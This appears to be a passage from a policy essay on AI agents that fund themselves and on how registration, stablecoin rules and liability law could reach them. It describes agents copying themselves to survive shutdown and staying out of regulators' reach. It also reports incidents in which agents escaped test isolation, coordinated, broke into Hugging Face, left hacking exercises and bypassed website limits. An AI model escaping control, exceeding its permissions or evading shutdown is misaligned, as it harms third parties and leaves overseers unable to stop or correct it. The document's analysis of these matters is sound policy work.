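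They describe four levels of independence. A level 1 agent runs on accounts and computing power that a sponsor provides, so the sponsor can shut it down by cutting these off. A level 2 agent earns enough to pay its own costs, but the firm that hosts it can still shut it down. A level 3 agent survives the loss of any one host because copies can run elsewhere. A level 4 agent can also change its own methods when markets or platform policies change.

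An agent reaches level 2 when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends in that period on running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Level 3 requires new copies to start faster than others can shut them down. Because level 2 depends on profit and loss, a gatekeeper could prevent this without blocking every payment. Raising the agent's costs above its revenue would be enough, once its savings ran out.

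There is little evidence that agents can meet this condition. Qu and colleagues cite one agent whose builder said it published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. They also cite a model developer's claim that its system can run for about $1 an hour in some configurations, which comes to $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and cost would have about $32 left for everything else. The two figures come from different systems, so they show only that the margin could be thin.

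In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, the best agents completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Agents have improved so much since then that this result is little use for estimating what they could earn now.

Qu and colleagues nevertheless consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They argue that the necessary parts already exist, including wallets, paid online work and computing power that software can rent. This makes the idea credible, but it doesn't show that the parts would work together for months with nobody to correct mistakes. Qu and colleagues are right, though, that an agent could support itself with just one narrow and reliably profitable line of work.

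### Spore.fun

The reported case closest to a self-sovereign agent is Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, explain that its agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves, and create successor agents. The agents run on a system whose secure hardware can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them. An earlier study that Hu and Fangting cite found that some agents survived under market pressure while others died out, and that successors came to behave differently from one another.

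Most of Hu and Fangting's paper is speculative design built around an invented technical standard dated 2035, but Spore.fun is a real project. Qu and colleagues are more sceptical of it. They say most such agents depend on one source of income, usually the sale of novelty tokens known as meme coins, so a change in one platform's policy could end them. People who buy an agent's token may also be paying for the novelty of the experiment, which makes the income resemble sponsorship. Spore.fun therefore shows that software can hold money and spend it to keep running, but it is much weaker evidence that software can support itself by selling something useful.

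A human may still profit from an agent that supports itself. Qu and colleagues compare agents that keep all their revenue with agents that share a wallet with their developer or send the developer any surplus. They expect agents that pay their developers to appear first, because developers want the money. That would help enforcement, since a developer who regularly receives an agent's profits is an obvious candidate for its principal and will probably want to convert some of those profits into dollars.

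### Where the money meets a gatekeeper

The wholesaler probably bought its $50,000 of stablecoin through an exchange, using dollars from its bank account, so the exchange knows the company. When the agent pays a seller's wallet directly, no firm can refuse the payment. If the seller then exchanges the coins for dollars, the seller has to use a second exchange. So even when the payment itself is unchecked, exchanges can check the buyer before it and the seller after it. But an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on its own upkeep doesn't need an exchange.

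Unlike the exchanges, the company that issued the coins can often freeze them at an address without knowing whose address it is. Most stablecoins run on smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that can permit or prohibit later transfers, according to FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026). The GENIUS Act, the American stablecoin law that takes effect in January 2027, will require issuers to be technically able to carry out lawful orders. Hu and Fangting therefore expect that agents nobody can switch off will instead be controlled by issuers that freeze their coins and services that refuse to deal with them.

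Somebody still has to connect the address with the misconduct, and a mistake could freeze the wages or stock payments of an honest business. Bitcoin and similar assets have no issuer that could be ordered to freeze them. But their prices move a lot, so they are a poor way to hold money for next month's server bill.

Hosting firms matter more for an agent with no human behind it, since it has to run somewhere. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring automated purchases of computing power for unusual patterns, making fully automated participation more costly, and using tests in sensitive settings to distinguish humans from software. Those tests fit the proposed rule badly, because a registered agent is supposed to buy things without a human present. The hosting firm needs to know who is accountable for the agent.

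How much a merchant knows about a buyer depends on what it sells. A supplier of bearings has to deliver them to a building that somebody owns or rents, while a seller of data may know only the buyer's wallet address. Mao and colleagues report that agents on one platform, Virtuals, made more than $3 million in transactions with each other without escrow or verification. The figure is unaudited and comes from people proposing a standard to add these protections, but it suggests that some sellers of digital services will trade without them.

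### Whose identity the American stablecoin proposal covers

On 22 June 2026, FinCEN and four banking regulators proposed that stablecoin issuers collect and verify much the same details about their customers as banks do. The proposal defines a customer as a person who opens an account with the issuer, and an account requires a formal relationship. Holding the issuer's coins or sending them to somebody else through a smart contract would not create that relationship. Suppose an exchange buys $10 million of stablecoin from an issuer and sells $50,000 of it to the wholesaler, whose agent spends it with a data seller. The issuer might have to identify the exchange, but not the wholesaler, the agent or the data seller. If the data seller later redeemed the coins directly with the issuer, it could become a customer, and the regulators asked for comments on whether the rule should address this more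 clearly.

The proposal would therefore reach very few holders. FinCEN estimates that stablecoins have hundreds of millions of users and expects no more than 300,000 to deal directly with issuers. Even if there were only 200 million users, direct customers would make up at most 0.15%. Many direct customers are large financial firms, and most big issuers set financial requirements that exclude ordinary users.

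The regulators explain that a smart contract doesn't gather the information needed to verify anyone. They think a duty to identify every user would be "nearly impossible" to meet and might cripple the industry. A register of agents would weaken part of this argument, since a smart contract could in principle check a signed credential before releasing a payment. But a wallet looks the same on a blockchain whether a human or an agent controls it. To keep out unregistered agents, the contract would have to require credentials from everyone, including people who send stablecoins to their relatives. Anyone who wants the proposal to cover later holders also has to justify that loss of privacy.

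Neither the proposal's definitions nor its questions for comment mention AI agents. FinCEN's existing definition of a person covers humans, companies and other entities with legal personality, so an agent could not become a customer in its own right. If the wholesaler opened an account with an issuer and let its agent operate it, the issuer would record the wholesaler as its customer. The regulators did ask whether the rule should discuss digital credentials, which could give them a chance to add information about delegation.

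The comment period closed on 21 August. In October the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its main stablecoin rule. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the OCC left money-laundering and sanctions duties to a separate rulemaking with the Treasury. The regulators do not appear to have finalised the identification rule by early December. Under the proposal, it would take effect 12 months after they do.

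Attention has moved to the firms between issuers and users. PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026) notes that a coin may pass through several wallets before anyone tries to convert it back into dollars. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in August the Treasury proposed extending GENIUS Act liability to exchanges. This would put more pressure on the places where people convert stablecoins, but it would not cover a payment between two private wallets.

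### Would an unregistered agent be "effectively unbanked"?

Arbel and colleagues argue that an unregistered agent would have trouble buying what it needs even if nobody blocked its wallet. They imagine an AI that runs an A-corp, the kind of registered company they propose, and secretly copies its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to somewhere outside the A-corp. The copied weights do nothing until they run on a computer, so the copy would need computing power. A seller could supply either the unregistered copy or a registered A-corp, but only a contract with the A-corp would protect the seller legally. They conclude that a copy without a well-funded A-corp of its own would be "effectively unbanked".

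Lacking a bank account is a serious handicap, but people without one still buy things with cash, and software can use stablecoins held in self-custody in much the same way. The argument holds only if sellers care who is buying, registered buyers compete for the same computing power, and countries apply similar rules.

Whether sellers care that an agent has no accountable principal depends largely on when they get paid. A supplier that delivers bearings and sends an invoice 30 days later needs someone it can sue. A hosting firm that takes payment in advance has much less need to sue. The buyer then bears more of the risk, because an unregistered agent that pays $1,000 and receives nothing can't go to court. Such an agent would therefore lean towards sellers with a good reputation to protect, which are also the most likely to ask for credentials.

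The threat of shared liability, which Arbel and colleagues also propose, gives sellers a better reason to check. Suppose a hosting firm makes $300 profit on a month's service to an unregistered agent, and there is a 1% chance that the agent will cause $50,000 of harm that a court makes the firm pay for. The expected liability is $500, so a large firm should refuse the business. A small firm with only $10,000 to lose has an expected liability of $100 and should accept it. A firm that would rather not know who its customer is makes the same calculation, but may also think that ignorance lowers its chance of being blamed. Making sellers liable whether or not they knew would remove that advantage, but the small firm would still have only $10,000 to lose and should still accept the business.

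The small firm might still charge extra for the risk. An agent that earns $1,050 a month can afford a server at $1,000 but not at $1,100. A higher price would shut down agents that barely cover their costs, and these may be most of the self-funding agents today. It would affect very profitable agents much less, and it will matter less to all agents if the cost of running AI models keeps falling.

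Competition from registered buyers can keep unregistered agents from buying computing power only when it is scarce. A hosting firm with one free server and two customers can choose the one with legal standing, but a firm with many idle servers can sell to both. Arbel and colleagues describe an economy already dominated by A-corps, and no such economy exists. Ordinary companies could replace A-corps in the argument, since sellers can sue them too, but sellers would still need a reason to turn away the extra sale.

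The argument also applies only to agents that buy computing power in their own name. An agent that used a nominee's account would look like an ordinary customer, and one that broke into somebody else's computers would not be buying computing power.

### Flags of convenience

Arbel and colleagues accept that agents operate across borders and that their system would eventually need international agreement. They suggest that countries could recognise each other's A-corps that meet minimum standards, as they already do with companies. Until then, they expect that if the largest economies act, other countries will have strong incentives to adopt similar rules.

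The history of shipping gives reasons to doubt this. Every merchant ship needs a nationality, but its owner can often choose which one. Panama and Liberia built two of the world's largest ship registries by offering foreign owners low costs and relatively light regulation. Critics call this arrangement a flag of convenience. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies, but this has done little to stop the practice.

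Registering agents would create the same temptation. A small country that registered 100,000 agents at $500 each would receive $50 million, while most of the harm from careless registration would fall on people elsewhere. Rich countries might be no stricter, since they did worse than offshore centres in the experiment on anonymous shell companies. The natural body to pressure lax registries would be the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries with serious weaknesses.

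Ports have done more than treaties to limit the damage from weak ship registries. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies, and few terminals will admit an uninsured oil tanker. The GENIUS Act similarly restricts access to the American market. FinCEN explains that the Act will bar exchanges and similar firms from offering people in the United States a payment stablecoin unless its issuer has permission or is a foreign issuer that meets certain requirements. Sanneh notes that the Treasury's August proposal raises new compliance questions about coins issued abroad, so it isn't yet clear how well this will work.

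A country could likewise control foreign agents mainly at the point of sale. It could accept a foreign registration only if the register named a principal whom its own courts could reach, and otherwise require a local guarantor. The comparison fails because a ship eventually has to dock, while an agent could run in one lax country, sell its services to customers there and buy what it needs from local firms. Such an agent would give up most of the world's customers. This would limit its earnings, but it might still cover its costs.

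### How much agent spending the rule can reach

The rule's reach depends on whether the agent has a human or firm behind it, whether that principal wants to be found, and how much the agent spends.

| Kind of agent | Payments of a few cents | Payments of thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Works openly for a known principal | One registration can cover all of them | Sellers can check the principal and the limit each time |
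| Works for someone who is hiding | Mostly out of reach until that person wants ordinary money | Exchanges and careful sellers can refuse or keep records |
| Pays its own way, with no human taking the profits | Largely out of reach unless an issuer freezes its coins | Within reach if large sellers and hosting firms check |

Agents working openly probably account for most of the money agents spend today. More than 10 million people have Meta's Muse agent, and its average purchase is over $200. If one in a hundred of those people had made a single purchase at that average, the total would be at least $20 million, about ten times the highest estimate in Hodge's analysis of what agents had paid through x402 since May 2025. The comparison is rough, because humans may have approved many of the Muse purchases and agents also use self-custody outside x402, but it suggests that a rule applied only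 by banks, card networks and exchanges would cover most of the money.

A check that applied only to large single payments would do worse against the agents that most worry AI safety researchers. At $1 an hour, an agent could run for a year on less than $9,000, and it might pay that in thousands of tiny amounts, all of which the check would miss. Lawmakers could instead require hosting firms to identify any customer whose purchases passed a certain total in a month. That would catch more self-funding agents, but it would also create records on many people who had only rented a server for a hobby.

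Qu and colleagues argue that central control can make self-sovereign agents less common but cannot prevent them from existing. They add that even a few could matter, as early computer viruses did. Both points seem right, so no one can promise that the law would keep all money away from agents with no principal. But to grow, an agent would have to buy much more computing power, and the firms able to supply it in bulk have enough to lose that a penalty for failing to check for a principal would influence them.

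## Who bears the loss when an agent escapes its principal?

An agent escapes when its principal loses effective control of it, for whatever reason, and it keeps acting. The wholesaler may have bought insurance and registered its purchasing agent with itself as principal, so that anyone the agent injures knows whom to sue. If the agent then stops responding to the wholesaler, the wholesaler's name is still on the register, and lawmakers have to decide whether it should still pay for the harm the agent causes.

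Suppose the agent stops responding on a Friday evening and keeps running on a server the wholesaler doesn't know about. Over the weekend it causes the accident from the discussion of insurance, but this time the wholesaler has no way to stop the agent. It deletes other customers' orders for bearings, and a factory that has never dealt with the wholesaler loses $2 million.

### Five ways to lose control

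If a criminal hijacks the agent by stealing its key or feeding it false instructions, the criminal ought to pay but has usually vanished, so the loss falls on somebody less guilty. If the wholesaler kept the key in a shared folder, there seems little reason for the factory to pay. If the criminal used a flaw in the developer's software that exposed every customer, it makes more sense for the developer to pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* describes an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which expects courts to look at approval requirements, logs and emergency shutdown mechanisms. The firm thinks judges may in practice ask who was best placed to prevent the harm.

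An agent can also exceed its instructions because of a fault, with no criminal involved. The wholesaler chose to use the agent and profits from it, but only the developer can correct the underlying model. Kolt cites the legal scholar Miriam Buiten's argument that developers and users should share liability because neither has complete control.

A hijacked agent and a faulty one may look identical afterwards, especially if the logs are gone. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better when evidence is truly unavailable, but argues that missing evidence shouldn't be treated as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. A court could therefore presume the explanation less favorable to whoever should have kept the log, which would give that party a good reason to keep one.

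An agent that copies itself elsewhere is harder to deal with, because the wholesaler may switch off the original and think the problem is over. Qu and colleagues expect copies to change their strategies as they run, so their behaviour drifts from the original design and becomes hard to trace to any human author. The wholesaler's responsibility should depend partly on what it allowed the original to do. An agent with permission to rent servers and move money has much of what it needs to copy itself, so a principal who grants both permissions takes a larger risk than one who grants neither.

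An agent may also start other agents that nobody asked for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on British criminal law, argues that each generation of agents is further removed from the user's instructions, until nobody can establish intent or foreseeability. The paper considers four possible defendants in each of five scenarios and finds no one to hold liable in 9 of the 20 combinations. This count overstates the gap, because one of the four defendants is always the AI agent itself. In civil law, the wholesaler should ordinarily be liable for agents that its own agent started, as it would be for any other tool. It has a better defence if somebody else's agent triggered them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers.

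Finally, a principal can abandon an agent. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has compared forgotten agents to space junk, "satellites lobbed into orbit and then forgotten". An owner who loses interest deserves little sympathy, because switching the agent off would have been easy. But *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an owner may die while the agent keeps running, and the heirs may not know it exists. The estate should owe what the owner would have owed, at least until the heirs have had time to find the agent and stop it. If registrations expired unless principals renewed them every few months, gatekeepers would notice most abandoned agents.

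### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In an early case involving a trivial sum, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 on eggs for Washington Post reporter Geoffrey Fowler in February 2025 without his approval. Haykel (2025) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that Fowler had logged the agent into his grocery account, and that OpenAI had built a safeguard to stop it from taking irreversible actions without permission. Because Fowler was both the agent's principal and its victim, the only dispute could be between him and OpenAI.

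The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was far more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when agents escaped systems meant to isolate them from the internet. Agents that should have worked separately exchanged messages, divided up the work and adopted one another's goals. They broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

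Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own agents had been involved. A register of agents would probably not have shortened that five-day gap, since agents that break into a system don't identify themselves. Once OpenAI made its announcement, though, the principal was known to be the developer, which could afford to pay.

State attorneys general have sought to hold OpenAI responsible for losing control of its products. The State Attorneys General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) told OpenAI on 4 August that its inability to control its products might endanger the public, and asked the company to preserve its records. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena and alleged a "complete lack of oversight". These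 are accusations, and no court has yet decided what OpenAI owes.

In another case, the operator and the developer were different organisations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went outside the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. AISI could have prevented the harm by cutting the connection, and Anthropic might have prevented it by training the model differently. A rule that named only one responsible party would leave out another that could have helped prevent the harm.

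In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour on real websites. Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, run commands on a server, reached data that a site kept behind a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says that it notified each agency and that the real-world impact was minimal. It withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, so outsiders must rely on its account of the impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

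The principal was known in all four cases, and in most of them it could still stop the agent once it noticed what was happening. They therefore provide little evidence about a small firm whose agent keeps running after the firm can no longer shut it down. Blycha and colleagues argue that, because of published incidents, a deployer knows or ought to know that agents can take unauthorised, irreversible actions. These incidents, like the official warnings after the gym case, make it harder for such a firm to plead in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

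### Should the last registered principal pay?

The simplest rule would make the last registered principal pay for the loss, regardless of how the agent escaped. This would be strict liability, which American courts mostly reserve for abnormally dangerous activities and certain product liability claims, according to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025).

An old version of this rule covers escaped wild animals. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, is liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper took every precaution and had no reason to think that particular animal was fierce. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only if the animal had a dangerous characteristic that the keeper knew about. Somebody who loses an animal remains its keeper until another person takes it over.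 If the same provision applied to AI agents, the wholesaler would remain liable after Friday evening.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a law on this model, with the user as keeper. Liability would depend on whether the user knew that the agent was dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards. That is closer to the rule for dogs, and the paper concedes that foreseeability would matter again, since the user of an agent that had never misbehaved would owe nothing. Lawmakers could instead apply the rule for tigers to agents with particular powers, such as those that can both rent servers and control their own money.

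The comparison with a tiger fails in two ways. First, a tiger's species is obvious and doesn't change, whereas a software update may suddenly make a harmless purchasing agent dangerous. Second, a criminal can steer a hijacked agent. Under the Animals Act, a thief who takes a tiger would also become its keeper, but the owner would remain liable. That is fair if the owner left the cage open but harsh if the thief defeated good locks.

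Employment law, by contrast, can spare the employer when an employee acts for his own purposes. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that an employer pays when a driver makes a detour on the employer's business, but not when the driver goes "on a frolic of his own". The UK Supreme Court drew the same distinction in 2020, when it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues to pursue a grudge against the company.

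The wholesaler might argue that its agent was on a "frolic", acting for its own purposes rather than doing its job. If courts accepted this, the principal's liability would shrink as its agent became more misaligned, and firms would benefit from not finding out what their agents were doing. The injured person would also be worse off than if a human employee had caused the harm. The Morrisons employee could be sued and went to prison, but neither can happen to an agent, which has no legal existence. Even a misaligned agent has no private life separate from its job, and its odd goals come from how somebody built and used it.

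Courts often decide whether someone counts as an employee by asking who controlled the work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a deployer probably satisfies this test if it keeps the power to configure, constrain and terminate its agent. The deployer loses that power when the agent escapes. A court that looked only at the period after the escape would find no control, so it should look at when the deployer gave the agent its permissions.

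Making the last principal pay would encourage principals to control their agents tightly. Xu counts this as a drawback, because sponsors would limit what their agents could do. But legislators should want some limits on an agent that can copy itself or spend money. As with any liability, the incentive is weaker for a firm with little to lose.

### The developer and the host

A developer resembles the defendant in *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir on his land. The water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he still had to pay, because someone who brings something onto his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it at his own risk.

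The escape of OpenAI's agents from an enclosure the company had built for them closely resembles the facts of Rylands v Fletcher. But English courts have narrowed the rule from that case so much that it would not apply. The claimant must have an interest in the land that the escape damaged, and the defendant must have used its own land in an extraordinary way. A stranger's unforeseeable act is a defence, so a hijacking might excuse the defendant. The wholesaler's case would fail even more plainly, because running a purchasing agent is becoming ordinary. Australia's highest court absorbed the rule into negligence in 1994.

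Lawmakers could keep the idea and drop the requirements about land. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* compares developers to chemical manufacturers and argues for strict criminal liability when an agent escapes its developer's safeguards and threatens a whole society or economy. It acknowledges the objection that researchers have tried for over twenty years to stop people from defeating such safeguards, without success. Strict liability can still make a developer delay a release until the benefits justify the risk, even if nobody knows how to make the safeguards secure.

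The economic argument for making developers bear the loss is that they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost, since they control the model's design, training and safety procedures. Haykel would presume the developer liable if a claimant shows that an agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it met the standards or, where none exist, that it maintained reasonable safeguards. Anat Lior, quoted by Axios, thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share.

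This allocation has limits. The developer didn't decide to put $50,000 in the wholesaler's wallet. A developer that had to pay for every escape might refuse small customers or forbid them to connect the agent to money. A developer that publishes an open model can't withdraw it once other people have copies, so liability would mainly affect whether it published its next model.

If a principal sues the developer for its own losses but was partly to blame, the amount it can recover depends on which American state's law applies. Suppose an escaped agent costs its principal $100,000, and a court finds the principal and the developer equally at fault. By Haykel's count, the principal would recover $50,000 in 35 states. It would recover nothing in ten others, which bar claims by anyone 50% or more to blame. It would also recover nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District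 of Columbia, which bar claims by anyone even 1% to blame. Haykel worries that users will often look at least half responsible because they supplied the login or payment details.

One compromise he discusses would give developers that pass outside audits immunity from claims by their own customers, but not from claims by uninvolved people. The wholesaler, which could negotiate or choose another product, would bear more of its own losses. The factory, which had no choice, could still sue the developer.

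Hosting firms are less able to prevent an escape but may be able to end it. Under European law, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content its customers store until it knows about the content and fails to act promptly. If the same rule applied to agents, a firm would become liable if an escaped agent was still running on its servers some hours after someone reported it. This would encourage quick responses to complaints but give the firm no reason to look for escapes itself. It would also work badly against an agent that can move to another host within those hours. Qu and colleagues would therefore keep some liability on anyone who materially enables or benefits from such an agent, especially if they left out required safeguards. A host that accepts rent from unidentified customers would fit that description.

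### Banks and payment refunds

Banks already absorb some losses when money leaves an account without the owner's permission. In the United States, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of noticing owes at most $50 of what the thief takes. After that, the limit rises to $500. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement may bear all the losses after that deadline. The bank pays the rest, so it has a strong reason to spot fraud, and the consumer's small share gives them a reason to report it.

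Britain goes further by protecting people whom fraudsters trick into sending money themselves. Since October 2024, the victim's bank has generally had to refund up to £85,000, and can recover half from the payment firm that received the money. The split matters because the receiving firm is often the only one that could have noticed a new account belonged to a criminal. Customers who were grossly negligent or took part in the fraud can lose the refund.

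These rules fit a hijacked agent best. If a thief takes over a consumer's shopping agent and uses it to buy gift cards, the consumer is in much the same position as if the thief had stolen the card. A faulty agent is different because American law doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card and code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use them. It is uncertain how this exception applies to software, which isn't a person, but logging an agent into an account is more like lending a card than losing one. It is similarly unclear under the British rules whether a fraudster who tricks an agent has tricked the customer.

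The wholesaler would get little from either scheme, because the American limits protect consumers and the British refunds cover only consumers, charities and very small businesses. Neither scheme covers stablecoins that an agent sends from a wallet whose keys it controls, since no payment firm handles the transfer.

Refund rules protect the person whose money went missing, but the factory lost production, and no payment caused that. It would be unfair to charge the wholesaler's bank $2 million for an act it could not see or refuse. A bank should share the loss only for payments it processed, and most clearly for those it let through after someone told it about the escape.

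### Leaving the loss with the victim, or sharing it

If nobody else has to pay, the loss stays with the factory, as it would after a lightning strike. This rule requires little administration and encourages people to protect themselves. Factories would hold more spare parts, and the supplier would back up its order book. Some of these precautions are worthwhile, and the supplier probably should bear part of the loss if any outside agent could delete its customers' orders. But the factory could not have foreseen the agent, and there would be too many careless agents if their owners could keep the profits without paying for the harm to strangers.

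A common fund would spread the loss among everyone who uses or sells agents. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes guarantee schemes funded at least partly by the AI industry and modelled on those that protect the financial system. The schemes would compensate people who probably couldn't recover their losses through the courts, either because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because a lawsuit would be too expensive. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to widespread strict liability, which they consider unduly punitive and a way of avoiding the foreseeability problem without solving it.

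Their objection is reasonable when the developer or user did nothing wrong. It is less persuasive once agents are known to escape, because a firm that keeps using them is accepting a risk for profit and can price that risk.

However, a fund can supplement liability rather than replace it. Haykel describes the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which compensates victims when the responsible party can't or won't pay, then tries to recover the money from that party. A similar fund would pay the factory quickly, and the wholesaler would still have a reason to be careful. Haykel warns that a fund without that right of recovery could create moral hazard. And if joining were voluntary, the developers with the safest systems would leave to avoid subsidising the rest.

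The cost would depend on how often agents escape, and nobody has the data to estimate that. Suppose there were a million registered agents and ten escapes a year, each causing $2 million of harm. The fund would pay out $20 million, or $20 per agent. If it recovered $1.4 million per escape from the principal and its insurer, the cost would fall to $6 per agent. Haykel suggests starting with a trial in a narrow field, such as unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum size, which would also produce some of the missing data.

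### Dividing the factory's $2 million

The wholesaler has liability insurance with a $1 million limit and net assets of $400,000, including the $50,000 in the wallet. This example assumes that it has no other creditors and that the policy covers an escaped agent. Courts often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, so the example also assumes that lawmakers have made an exception for harm by AI agents.

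Under strict liability, the factory wins even though the wholesaler was careful. The insurer pays $1 million, and the wholesaler pays $400,000 and goes out of business. The factory recovers $1.4 million and bears the other $600,000. It gets $50,000 less if only the agent can move the money in the wallet and the stablecoin's issuer doesn't freeze it in time.

If the law requires negligence, and the wholesaler had limited the agent's permissions, installed the updates and read the logs, the wholesaler owes nothing. Its insurer owes nothing either, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder is liable to pay. The factory therefore gets none of the $1 million of cover, though lawmakers may have made that cover compulsory to protect people like the factory's owners. The factory also can't claim the $50,000 in the wallet, which still belongs to the wholesaler. Qu and colleagues suggest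 attaching legal obligations directly to the funds an agent holds. Such a law would give the factory the $50,000, which is 2.5% of its loss.

A common fund would pay the factory in full in both situations, but it would recover very different amounts.

| Rule | Insurer | Wholesaler, including the wallet | Common fund | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no fund | $1 million | $400,000 | None | $600,000 |
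| Negligence, wholesaler not at fault, no fund | $0 | $0 | None | $2 million |
| Strict liability with a fund | $1 million | $400,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Negligence, wholesaler not at fault, with a fund | $0 | $0 | $2 million | $0 |

The amounts show who finally bears each part of the loss, after the fund has recovered what it can.

A developer could replace the fund in some cases. Suppose a court holds both companies liable because a flaw in the model contributed to the escape. If the court assigns 20% of the liability to the developer, the developer pays $400,000 and the wholesaler owes $1.6 million. The wholesaler and its insurer can pay only $1.4 million, which leaves the factory $200,000 short. If the developer's share is 30% or more, the factory recovers everything, because the wholesaler and its insurer can cover the rest. Some states would let the factory collect the missing $200,000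 from the developer even at 20%. That protects victims well, but it makes a rich defendant with a small part in the accident cover what a poor defendant can't pay.

Of the four approaches, strict liability backed by a fund best protects the factory and future victims, but it bankrupts a wholesaler that did nothing wrong. The wholesaler did choose to run the agent, and in 2026 it could have bought more insurance, with limits far above $1 million. That is a fair reason to hold it strictly liable if it could afford the premium and the insurer did not exclude escapes. Otherwise, there is a good case for limiting what a careful principal must pay from its own pocket, provided it acts as soon as it knows the agent has escaped.

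### When should the principal's liability end?

When an agent escapes, a quick response matters more than in most accidents. A card network can cancel the agent's credential, an issuer can freeze its coins and a hosting firm can look for it, but only after someone reports the escape. The law should therefore require principals to report a loss of control promptly. Existing duties are narrower. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for instance, requires developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone, within 15 days. It doesn't cover a wholesaler's purchasing agent, and its deadline is long for software that can do $2 million of damage in a weekend.

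Whether the wholesaler would report depends on what it expects to lose. Suppose it has no insurance and notices the escape on Saturday morning, before any harm. The agent has a 50% chance of causing the $2 million loss if the wholesaler stays silent, and the gatekeepers can cut that chance to 10% if it reports. A wholesaler that is sure to be identified has an expected loss of $200,000 if it stays silent (50% of $400,000) and $40,000 if it reports (10% of $400,000), so it reports.

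But if the wholesaler stays silent, perhaps nobody will connect it with the agent. If the chance of being traced is below 20%, the expected loss from silence is below $40,000. Registration helps by making tracing more likely. A fine for failing to report would help mainly when the escape does no harm, since a firm that already owes more than it has can't pay a fine as well.

Lawmakers could reward the report by ending the principal's liability for anything the agent does afterwards. The wholesaler would then report at once, but it would also have much less reason to prevent escapes, because an escape it noticed quickly would cost it nothing.

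A limit would be better than a complete cut-off. Suppose a principal that reports promptly owes no more than $100,000 of its own money for later harm, while its insurance remains fully available to the victim. Reporting would then cost the wholesaler an expected $10,000, and silence would be cheaper only if the chance of being traced were below 5%. If the harm happened anyway, the factory would get $1 million from the insurer and $100,000 from the wholesaler, and the fund would cover the remaining $900,000. American oil-spill law similarly limits what a shipowner owes, but the owner loses the limit if it fails to report the spill, fails to cooperate with the clean-up, or was grossly negligent.

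A principal's liability could end completely once someone else has gained the power to prevent the harm. The rule on lent debit cards works this way. Once the consumer tells the bank that the borrower may no longer use the card, the bank bears any later losses, because it can block the card. Likewise, once the wholesaler reports the escape, it should owe nothing for purchases the card network still approves. But no one gains comparable power over a copy of the agent on an unknown server, so ending the wholesaler's liability for that copy would only move the loss to the factory.

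The deadline also needs a starting point. OpenAI says that one of its internal teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The company's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, and it disclosed its involvement two days later. OpenAI was weeks late if the deadline runs from when any employee sees the warning signs, but quick if it runs from when the company understands what has happened. The second test would reward firms whose staff don't talk to each other, so the deadline should run from when a reasonably organised company would have understood. Firms would also report earlier if the law allowed a provisional report that did not count as an admission of fault.

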